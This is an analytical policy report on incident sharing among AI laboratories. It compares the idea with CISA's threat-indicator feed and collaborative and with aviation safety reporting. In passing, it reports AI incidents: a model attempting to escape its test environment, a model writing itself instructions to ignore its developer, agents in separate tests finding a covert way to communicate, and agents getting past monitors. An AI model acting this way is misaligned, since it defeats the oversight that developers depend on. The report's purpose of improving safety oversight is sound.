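OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. The details can be delayed by security concerns, legal duties or the need to let others fix a flaw. If reviewers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership.

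The deadlines would have made a large difference to the six cases that OpenAI published the same day, the earliest of which dated from October 2025. They would have made less difference in July, when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it and Anthropic published its own cases four business days after finding them. A breach of another company would probably go on the slowest track, so the cases most urgent for other laboratories could have no firm deadline. A private notice within two days, followed by a public account, would suit such cases better.

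The process also depends on OpenAI to decide what qualifies for disclosure. CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures and said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. A forum is a natural place to start, because its members could each classify the same 20 past cases and see where they disagree.

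### Tens of thousands of events

In October, Asianet Newsable relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These ranged from hijacked websites to attempts to get round a safeguard in tests designed to provoke such attempts. A laboratory may run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a rate of a few per cent produces thousands of incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one kind of test, where it could not complete the task any other way. Such attempts are test results, and few other laboratories would need to hear about each one.

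Laboratories have to sort events before sending them to a forum, because the forum could not read them all. If six laboratories each submitted 10,000 events a year and somebody spent ten minutes on each event, the reading alone would take 10,000 hours, nearly nine times as long as the monthly meetings in the earlier estimate.

Automated sorting is hard because serious events are rare. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a monitor caught all six but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, staff would need about 350 hours to clear them.

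The companies also count differently. Anthropic grouped its six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation affected. OpenAI counted one case where a model had inserted instructions to itself, across 27 summaries, to ignore its developer. The British institute counted 19 separate instances in its tests. Until forum members agree on a unit, a laboratory that reports 5,000 events may have had fewer problems than one that reports 50.

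Sorting only by harm would also discard some of the most useful cases. The first message on the OpenAI agents' board, on 12 May, asked whether anyone had a missing file. It did no harm, and a reviewer with thousands of other cases could reasonably have passed over it. But it was worth sending to other laboratories because agents in separate tests had found a way to communicate, which few testers would have thought to check for. A forum's sorting rules therefore need to consider harm, novelty, and whether other laboratories could have the same problem without knowing it.

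## Two US government cybersecurity programmes and their falling participation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs two voluntary programmes for exchanging information about cyberattacks with companies and other government bodies. Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016, is a feed that passes data between computers. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021, brings people together to respond to attacks and plan for future ones. The feed lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024. Some of the Collaborative's members have also complained of declining participation, but CISA does not appear to have published attendance figures.

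### How the feed works

The feed carries threat indicators, such as malicious addresses and file fingerprints, along with measures for blocking attacks. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before Congress passed a law on it in 2015.

After signing an agreement and connecting its systems, an organisation can submit indicators in a standard format. Software flags possible personal information, and a CISA analyst removes anything unrelated to the threat. CISA then adds the indicator to one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for outside organisations that sign a further agreement. A recipient's software can block an address listed in the indicator before anyone has read about it.

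CISA also adds indicators from commercial suppliers and from classified intelligence. It removes the secrets from the intelligence first, but the background often stays classified. A hospital may therefore receive an internet address with no explanation of why it is dangerous. The hospital should block the address if it belongs to a criminal, but if it belongs to a shared server that the hospital's payroll company also uses, blocking it could stop staff from being paid. If CISA added that a criminal group used the address to attack hospitals from 3 to 9 March, the hospital's analyst would know what to search for in her logs and that the hospital might not need a permanent block.

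### Millions of indicators with little context

The department's internal auditor, the DHS Office of Inspector General, has reviewed the feed five times. Its 2020 report, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, found that the number of indicators grew from nearly 180,000 in 2016 to more than 4 million in 2018. But 11 of the 17 participants the auditors asked said the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response. Six had to add information from other suppliers. Five called the programme effective or helpful.

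Only 2 of 188 participants sent CISA any indicators in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. Free-riding probably explains some of this, because participants receive the feed whether or not they add to it. Smaller agencies and companies also lacked the staff to convert reports into the feed's format, although they could send them by email, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). An emailed report might have included the missing explanation, so the format may have kept out some of the most useful material.

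CISA could have converted those reports itself, but the feed had no dedicated staff in 2017 or 2018. Its manager had other duties and spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

The 2022 audit found much the same problems. The eight participants the auditors interviewed generally said the information was not consistently useful. Some indicators were false positives, which flagged harmless addresses or files as threats. CISA could not verify how many indicators it had shared, because in 2018 it had shut down the dashboard that counted them for lack of staff. In March 2022 it finished an upgrade that added fields for context, a better confidence score and a way for participants to state whether they thought an indicator was malicious. These changes addressed the right problem, but the context fields help only if contributors fill them in.

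False positives also take up a lot of staff time at this scale. A participant that receives 5 million indicators a year gets nearly 14,000 a day. If software handles 99.9% of them and a person spends ten minutes on each of the rest, the checking takes more than two hours a day. Every participant has to repeat that work, whereas CISA could have checked each doubtful indicator once for all of them.

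### Two declines with different causes

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for each year:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
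| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

The last column may be unreliable because the auditors could not validate the figures for 2019 and 2020, and the totals seem to count an indicator once for each collection it enters.

A 2024 audit reported that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the number of indicators fell by 93 per cent, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The two declines happened mostly at different times. Participation halved in 2021, while the number of indicators fell by only 18 per cent. The number of indicators then fell by 92 per cent from its 2021 level in 2022, although the feed lost just 15 more participants that year.

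One federal partner accounts for nearly all of the drop in volume. It shared about 9 million indicators in 2021. A change in the law then moved the role to another federal body, which shared only 16,697 in 2022, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The new partner had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the feed.

The numbers for each collection support this explanation. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834. Subtracting those figures from the yearly totals shows that the other collections barely changed, with about 404,000 indicators in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022.

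To prevent this loss, CISA needed to confirm that the new partner could send data before the old one stopped. A recruitment campaign would not have helped. An AI forum could lose most of its warnings in the same way if one laboratory's red team supplied them and then moved to another department.

The fall in participants is harder to explain. The auditors blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. CISA paused promotion of the feed in May 2022 without explanation, and it never launched a planned online marketplace that would have advertised the service. At least one major organisation learned of the feed only through its own research.

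But 154 of the 169 participants that left between 2020 and 2022 had gone by the end of 2021, before the pause began. The pause may have contributed more to the losses in 2023, when another 46 non-federal participants left. The lack of a strategy could have mattered in 2021, and CISA also lost two contractor positions on the feed that August. It's unclear from the yearly figures whether participants left before or after those positions were lost. CISA held inaccurate contract information about participants, so some of the 304 may have been participants only on paper. Since few had ever contributed, the most useful step would have been to telephone those that left and ask what they had done with the indicators.

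### Whether the auditors measured the right thing

The SANS Institute criticised the 2024 audit for judging the feed mainly by the volume of information it carried, without asking whether it had prevented or limited any attacks. It also objected to the auditors treating the feed as CISA's only way of sharing threats quickly with companies. CISA had other services, including a list of software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The SANS Institute accepted that the fall in volume was real and that the auditors had answered the narrow question they had set themselves.

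The first criticism is persuasive. Losing 9 million indicators would do little harm if most were out of date, and might even save recipients some work. A shorter list that explained each entry could be far more useful. But the feed's quality already looked poor before its volume fell. The auditors had asked users about quality in 2020 and 2022, while volume was rising, and most were dissatisfied.

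The 2024 rebound supports the argument against counting indicators. A single private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and passed on data from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two collections, making up 83 per cent of the federal one and 89 per cent of the public one. Without it, the yearly total would have been at most about 2.3 million. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that CISA was relying too heavily on one partner, as it had before 2022.

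The auditors asked 135 participants for their opinions of the feed. Only 10 replied, all private organisations, and they found it useful and effective. Participants who had stopped paying attention to the feed were probably less likely to reply, so CISA can infer little about the other 125 from these answers.

CISA estimated that the feed cost an average of $1 million a month to run. With 105 participants, that is about $114,000 a year for each, not counting their own staff time. If the running cost was the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11.40 to $1.17, almost entirely because one company had connected. A better measure would be the cost per attack that a recipient found or blocked because of the feed, but CISA does not appear to have published it. For 2021 and 2022, CISA could not separate the feed's costs from its other spending on information sharing, which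 came to $31 million and $35 million.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Members of the Collaborative can ask the person who found a dangerous address why it is dangerous, which recipients of the feed cannot easily do. CISA set up the Collaborative in August 2021 to let companies and government agencies exchange intelligence and write joint plans for defending against attacks. By May 2024 it had 321 partners, many of them competitors, from sectors such as energy, banking, health care and water.

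In June 2024, CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the Collaborative in *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform*. People who briefed the committee consistently said that the Collaborative had been valuable to national security. Ron Green, a Mastercard fellow who chaired the review, described overwhelming support among the partners his group consulted, according to CyberScoop's *Panel advises CISA on how to improve industry-government collaboration project*. Some other participants had complained to Politico about mismanagement, slow responses to tips and too few technical experts.

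Both accounts can be true. The committee spoke to what Green called "a good subset" of the partners, and members who had lost interest may have been harder to reach. The complaints were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many people shared them. The committee did not publish attendance figures or a count of the warnings members had acted on.

Its first recommendation was about who attends and what they discuss. Companies had sent both technical and policy staff, and policy questions sometimes distracted the group from defending networks. The committee wanted daily work to concentrate on actual or potential attacks, with the Collaborative available to advise policymakers. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, acknowledged that this asked companies to change their habits, because many usually dealt with the government through lawyers or government affairs staff.

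The committee also asked for clear rules on who could join and remain a member, and on who could use shared meeting spaces. Members had told it that they wanted to meet in person as well as online. Its third recommendation was a "smart Rolodex", a list of members and what each is good at. Easterly (2024), in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, accepted all three recommendations:

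| Recommendation | CISA's reply | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on defending networks rather than on policy | Agreed. It had opened new channels for urgent incidents and begun a monthly summary of current work, and it planned exchanges on cloud and industrial security | Whether companies would send more technical staff |
| Set membership criteria within 60 days, and formalise the use of meeting spaces | Agreed. It was studying its criteria and planned smaller groups based on members' skills, projects or roles | The criteria themselves. The explanation did not mention meeting spaces |
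| List members' skills, and test the arrangements at least twice a year | Agreed. It was adding members' capabilities to a database and would use exercises to test the arrangements | How quickly the database would help CISA find the right company |

The committee had asked for membership criteria within 60 days. The reply came after 127 days and promised the criteria within 60 days of the director's acceptance. It was dated 10 October but listed an AI exercise in late September as upcoming. These were small paperwork lapses, but companies still did not know whether they could join.

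The smaller groups were probably the most important part of the reply. If all 321 partners shared a one-hour call equally, each would have about 11 seconds to speak. A dozen companies that all run industrial control systems would also have more to discuss with each other.

### Why emergencies went better than routine work

The committee credited the Collaborative with providing substantial value during two emergencies. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, software that thousands of products use to record events. A few months later, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised fears of cyberattacks on American companies. People who briefed the committee particularly praised the nearly immediate, two-way flow of intelligence during the Ukraine response.

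An emergency solves several problems for the convener of a forum. When a flaw like the one in Log4j appears, a software company knows whether its own products contain the faulty code, and a security company can see which attacks its customers are facing. They can pool this information by asking each other questions with definite answers, such as "Has anyone tested the fix?" Engineers need those answers the same day, which gives them a reason to attend and their managers a reason to let them.

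Sharing is also easier in an emergency because companies have less to hide. Most of the companies had not written Log4j, and everyone already knew about its flaw. In the Ukraine response, the likely attacker was outside the group. Routine planning may instead require a company to tell competitors about weaknesses in its own systems, with no deadline and perhaps no benefit for years. If the expected attack never comes, nobody learns whether the plan would have worked.

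This explanation is plausible, but it rests on testimony from people who took part. Companies had strong reasons to repair Log4j even without the Collaborative, and no one has measured how much the meetings sped up the repairs. People are also more likely to remember a dramatic response than a quiet month in which an exchange prevented a problem.

The twice-yearly exercises the committee proposes could make routine work more like an emergency, because each exercise has a particular event, a deadline and a question for each participant. Exercises can also reveal problems, such as an out-of-date phone number for a company's night engineer, when little is at stake.

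### The law that protects companies when they share

Both programmes operate alongside the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers confusingly abbreviate to CISA 2015 even though the agency has the same initials. The Act does several things for companies that share information about cyber threats, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It:

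- exempts them from antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information with each other;
- protects them from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes;
- preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection for information they share with the government, and exempts that information from public records requests;
- limits how federal agencies may use the information.

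Some of these protections could help AI laboratories, but they probably don't cover everything the laboratories want to share. The Act's definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that makes a model break into a network might qualify. One that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus is less likely to qualify, and a score on a test for deception probably doesn't. A laboratory would need its lawyers to check each kind of message before relying on the Act.

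The Act was due to expire after ten years, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The Act lapsed when Congress failed to fund the government |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another brief lapse, a new law extended it to 30 September and covered the earlier gaps retroactively |
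| September 2026 | A temporary funding law extended it to 11 December |

Industry groups say this uncertainty discourages sharing, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on how much information companies shared. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. A two-year lapse could have a much larger effect because, without the Act, lawyers would need to approve new sharing agreements.

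The feed's record is another reason to be cautious about what legal protection can achieve. Participation fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the Act was fully in force. Companies may need protection before they will share, but protection won't persuade them to spend time on indicators they can't use. The industry's strongest examples again come from emergencies. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks.

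The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk reported that the Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed the longer extension.

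### A convener with fewer staff

Staff shortages had hampered the feed from its early years, and in 2025 they spread across CISA. By February 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff and closed entire divisions, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Organisations that used to ask CISA for help were turning to industry alliances, consultants and other governments. Two information sharing centres for state and local governments also lost their funding.

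These cuts came after most participants had left the feed, so they can't have caused that decline. But they make it harder to reverse, because CISA needs staff to recruit contributors and add context. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported in November that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, after operating with nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The new staff will need time to rebuild contacts with companies.

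In July 2026 the department also created ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils through which government and industry can discuss risks to essential services and advise CISA. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, authorised to operate for an initial two years. The councils could help CISA find the right people in each industry, but they could also become more meetings for policy staff, which the advisory committee had wanted the Collaborative to avoid.

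### The planned AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats among the companies that run essential services. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have opened the centre or published its budget, membership rules or reporting form.

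The government has moved faster on Gold Eagle, a related clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (now called the Department of War) manage it. AI developers and operators of essential services take part voluntarily. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and helps decide which to repair first. It then passes the flaws on through a disclosure system run by Carnegie Mellon University.

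The table compares what the government has published about the two projects with the faults of the earlier programmes:

| Earlier fault | AI-ISAC plan | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators lacked context or were false | No published method for checking reports | Checks flaws and removes duplicates before passing them on |
| A few contributors supplied most of the data | No published plan for finding contributors | Seeks reports from several AI developers, but has published no breakdown of who sends them |
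| Policy discussion displaced technical work | Technical subject, but no rules on who attends | Concentrates on finding and repairing flaws |
| Legal protections could lapse | Would probably depend partly on the 2015 Act | Depends on the Act |
| The convener was short of staff | The department that has cut CISA's staff would lead it | Three agencies share the work |

The AI-ISAC plan specifies who would lead the centre and whom it would serve, but addresses almost none of the earlier faults. Gold Eagle deals with poor information more directly, because someone checks each flaw before others spend time on it. Its dependence on the Act could be a serious weakness. In a July letter, industry associations called Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk" if Congress did not extend the Act. They were lobbying for the extension, but they attributed the warning about this dependence to the administration.

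Gold Eagle also covers only part of what AI laboratories need to share. Its purpose includes flaws in a hospital's software, but may not include jailbreaks or agents that escape a test environment. The Frontier Model Forum's six members share information about jailbreaks through its channel, but hospitals are not members. The AI-ISAC could connect the two groups by telling hospitals which models and products a jailbreak affects and what to change, without sending them the jailbreak itself.

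To do that, the centre would need good relations with the companies that run essential services. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported in November that the White House had left CISA out of a new AI task force, and that experts thought the task force could therefore struggle to work with those companies. If the department leads the AI-ISAC while another group makes decisions on AI security, a laboratory may not know which to call.

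The AI-ISAC could avoid the feed's biggest mistake by accepting fewer reports and paying people to check them. If it received 2,000 reports a year and an analyst spent an hour on each, calling the sender and adding missing context, the work would take a little more than one person's working year. It could accept reports by email, so small companies could contribute without first rebuilding their systems.

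## Aviation safety reporting and the meetings between airlines

Experts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) have read and checked voluntary safety reports since 1976. The system grew out of a crash that a warning between airlines might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

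The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted crews to report such mistakes. But it also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this would discourage pilots from trusting the new system. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the system and agreed to pay for it.

### From a pilot's report to a repaired taxiway

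NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes an event or a hazard online or by post.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. They combine reports of the same event.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it. NASA also discusses some alerts with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference.
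4. For reports that need fuller analysis, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter. It returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof that he or she filed it.
6. NASA adds the finished record to a public database and destroys the original.

NASA keeps the reporter's name long enough to ask questions, which it could not do with an anonymous tip. It then removes the name, so it has none to give to anyone.

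NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself. In 2023 it sent Los Angeles airport an alert about confusing taxiway markings. An airport representative replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to see in bad weather, so the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA cites this as a success, but a few successes can't show how often recipients do nothing.

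Participation in NASA's aviation safety reporting program has grown, while the US government's cybersecurity feed lost most of its participants. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), and generally more than 10,000 a month by April 2026. In February 2026, a slightly quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. People who can fix hazards therefore get a short list, whereas participants in the cybersecurity feed had to sort through thousands of indicators a day.

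Producing that short list takes a lot of skilled work. If the two analysts who read each report spend five minutes each on it, which is a guess, the first reading alone takes 68 hours every working day, or full-time work for eight or nine people. In its briefing, NASA says that its analysts have more than 600 years of combined experience, but not how many analysts there are. An older article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, put the number at about ten, all part-time. They could fully process only a fifth of the reports, and the system's director said that its funding had not risen since 1997.

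### What the protection covers

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
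- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

A pilot who accidentally strays onto a runway has a good reason to report it within ten days, because the FAA promises to waive penalties for pilots who do. The FAA also may not use the report itself as evidence against the pilot. A pilot who strays onto a runway deliberately, or whose mistake causes a crash, gets no protection. The promise to waive penalties also does not bind an employer or someone who sues.

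### How competing airlines pool their data

Airlines also learn from their own pilots' reports and from the data their aircraft record in flight. They compare findings at InfoShare, a closed meeting, and through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which pools data. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA turn shared findings into agreed safety measures through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

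InfoShare is an invitation-only meeting held twice a year. Nolen, then acting head of the FAA, said in his speech *InfoShare Meeting, Baltimore, MD* that more than 1,300 people took part in one meeting. If each of them stayed for two eight-hour days, which is another guess, they spent a combined 20,800 hours there, about 18 times the total for a year of monthly calls among six laboratories. Few people can speak in a crowd of that size, but smaller groups meet there too. In *InfoShare Works*, Huerta, an earlier FAA head, mentioned separate gatherings for directors of safety and directors of maintenance.

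MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details from the data that members send to ASIAS, combines the data and returns the results on dashboards. An airline can see how it compares with the others without seeing any one competitor's records. In 2007 Nolen was among those who called for bringing ASIAS into the InfoShare meetings. Huerta later said that ASIAS had grown from four airlines to 44 operators in seven years. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

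Nolen recalled that some operators would not submit data at first unless others did too. Laboratories face the same difficulty in the sharing game, where neither has a reason to go first. Nolen said the industry had overcome it but did not say how. ASIAS members do get benefits that outsiders can't. A business operator with 1,000 flights a year has too few to reveal reliable patterns, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* lists access to the dashboards and to InfoShare among the reasons for such operators to join.

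The rules on confidentiality are strict. Huerta promised airlines that the FAA would not use what they disclosed against them. A board of ASIAS members representing operators, unions, manufacturers and government controls access to the pooled data. Even the NTSB may request data only about specific accidents involving US airlines, and it needs the board's approval to get the data and separate approval to publish it.

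Huerta described a case that went through the whole process. Pilots at regional airlines warned the FAA of a risk in the way flight computers were programmed for certain departures. Analysts used ASIAS to examine the problem, and CAST then adopted measures to improve the design of these departures and the training of pilots and controllers. At each stage, someone had a definite job and passed the result to someone who could use it.

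### How much of the improvement came from sharing

Huerta said the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had fallen by more than 80 per cent in ten years. Nolen later claimed a fall of 95 per cent over 25 years. Huerta attributed the improvement to better aircraft and new regulations as well as to cooperation. Pilots' training also changed.

Huerta's figure of an 80 per cent fall in risk can't show how much each cause contributed. Two invented examples both fit it. In the first, better aircraft halve the risk, and new rules and training remove 30 per cent of what is left, leaving 35 per cent of the original risk. Sharing must then remove 43 per cent of that remainder to bring the risk down to a fifth of its original level. In the second, better aircraft cut the risk by 60 per cent, and rules and training halve the remainder, which already brings it down to a fifth, so sharing contributes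 nothing.

Huerta did not say which ten years he meant. If they were 1998 to 2008, ASIAS can explain very little of the fall, because it had only just started by the end of that period. Airlines had other ways to cooperate, including ASRS, but their effects are hard to separate from those of regulation. For example, NASA says reports to ASRS contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, so any accident the rule prevented would be evidence for both sharing and regulation.

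NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its reports prevented. Individual cases like the departure procedures are therefore more convincing than the national total, because they connect a specific warning to a specific change. They would be more convincing if the FAA published how often crews made the error before and after the change.

### The records of close encounters near Reagan airport

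On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided about half a mile from Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter path. A helicopter over the river's east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway. The gap was smaller farther out over the water.

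After the collision, the NTSB gathered records of earlier close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports to their companies | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
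| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The 15,214 encounters made up 1.6 per cent of commercial flights at the airport, and not all were dangerous. In many of them, one pilot may have had the other aircraft in sight and been keeping clear of it. The 85 closest encounters are more worrying. Relevant pilot reports were also hard to find, because only about one in 190 of the 16,116 voluntary reports that airline pilots had filed related to the airport concerned a close call with a helicopter. Some of these described the problem clearly. In April 2024 a pilot told ASRS about flying over a helicopter roughly 300 feet below, with no warning from controllers, and suggested timing the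 helicopters to keep them away from landing aircraft.

One common measure made Reagan airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely. It gave these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system does not give them to aircraft descending below 900 feet, so the count left out any near-collisions at the most dangerous place, where landing jets crossed Route 4.

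### Who could have acted

The NTSB also asked what each organisation had known and done:

| Organisation | Information it had | What it did before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Controllers' reports, some pilots' reports and radar data | Did not identify the collision risk, and rejected proposals to reduce it |
| ASIAS | Pilots' and controllers' reports, flight data and radar data | Identified some risk near bridges farther from the airport |
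| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and flight data, and summaries from ASIAS | Reviewed ASIAS data every month, but found no increased risk |
| US Army | No near-miss reports from the area and no programme to analyse its helicopters' flight data | Did not join ASIAS or request FAA data |
| Working group of tower controllers | Daily experience of the traffic | Proposed moving or closing part of Route 4 |

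Better sharing could have helped some aircraft operators. PSA took part in InfoShare and ASIAS, but ASIAS data reached it three to six months late and it had no access to the radar measurements. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in passing jets. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one operator changed its procedures after learning of this, and a message naming the flight and the time was enough for it to act.

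Access to other organisations' data would not have been enough for the Army, because it also had no way to notice when its own helicopters exceeded the altitude limit. A later analysis found that 260 of 523 flights by Army and other helicopters on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the limit at least once. The brigade's safety manager could spend only half his time on flight safety, and its pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision.

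The FAA was responsible for the route and already had plenty of information about it. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the controllers' working group proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport. The group made further proposals in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted the proposals. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because the term applied to ground movements and the chart's specification did not include it.

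Two routine checks could still have caught the problem. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter chart, but the FAA could not produce evidence that anyone had done it. An automated system also flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers did not classify any of them as a near collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, which can miss encounters that are legal but dangerous, especially when the route itself is unsafe.

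The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations. The controllers had already identified this route, which makes the failure harder to excuse, even though the FAA had many other airports to watch and a pattern is easier to see after a crash. The FAA removed the section from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision and more than eleven years after the near miss that had prompted the controllers' first proposal.

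The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of these encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. These changes would let more people see a risk, but they would not by themselves have made the FAA answer its controllers. A rule requiring a named manager to accept or reject each proposal within 60 days, with reasons, would have done that more directly.

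### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Organisers of AI forums often use aviation as a model, and the draft SAFE exchange uses ASRS as an example. But several features that make sharing easier for airlines are weaker or missing among AI laboratories.

Airlines use many of the same aircraft, airports and charts, so a correction to one chart helps them all. They rarely compete by claiming to be safer than one another, although Huerta acknowledged that they might worry about losing a competitive edge. AI laboratories build their own models and compete for customers partly on reliability. A pilot who reports a confusing taxiway reveals nothing about the airline's business, whereas an engineer who explains how an agent got past a monitor may reveal how the monitor works or how the laboratory trained the agent.

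Removing names is also less effective in a small group. Any of dozens of airlines could have sent a report that mentions a common type of aircraft, so NASA's analysts can remove the airline's name and leave a useful report. But if a report from one of six AI laboratories mentions a feature that only two of them offer, a reader has an even chance of guessing the sender. If an analyst removes the feature too, the report may no longer include the cause of the problem.

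Delays could also matter more for AI laboratories than for airlines. A hazard on an airport chart can last for decades, so a warning that takes six months can still save lives. With a delay of three to six months, like the one PSA reported, an AI model could be out of use before a warning about it arrived. Nolen complained that, even with a delay of weeks, risks could change before anyone in aviation learned of them.

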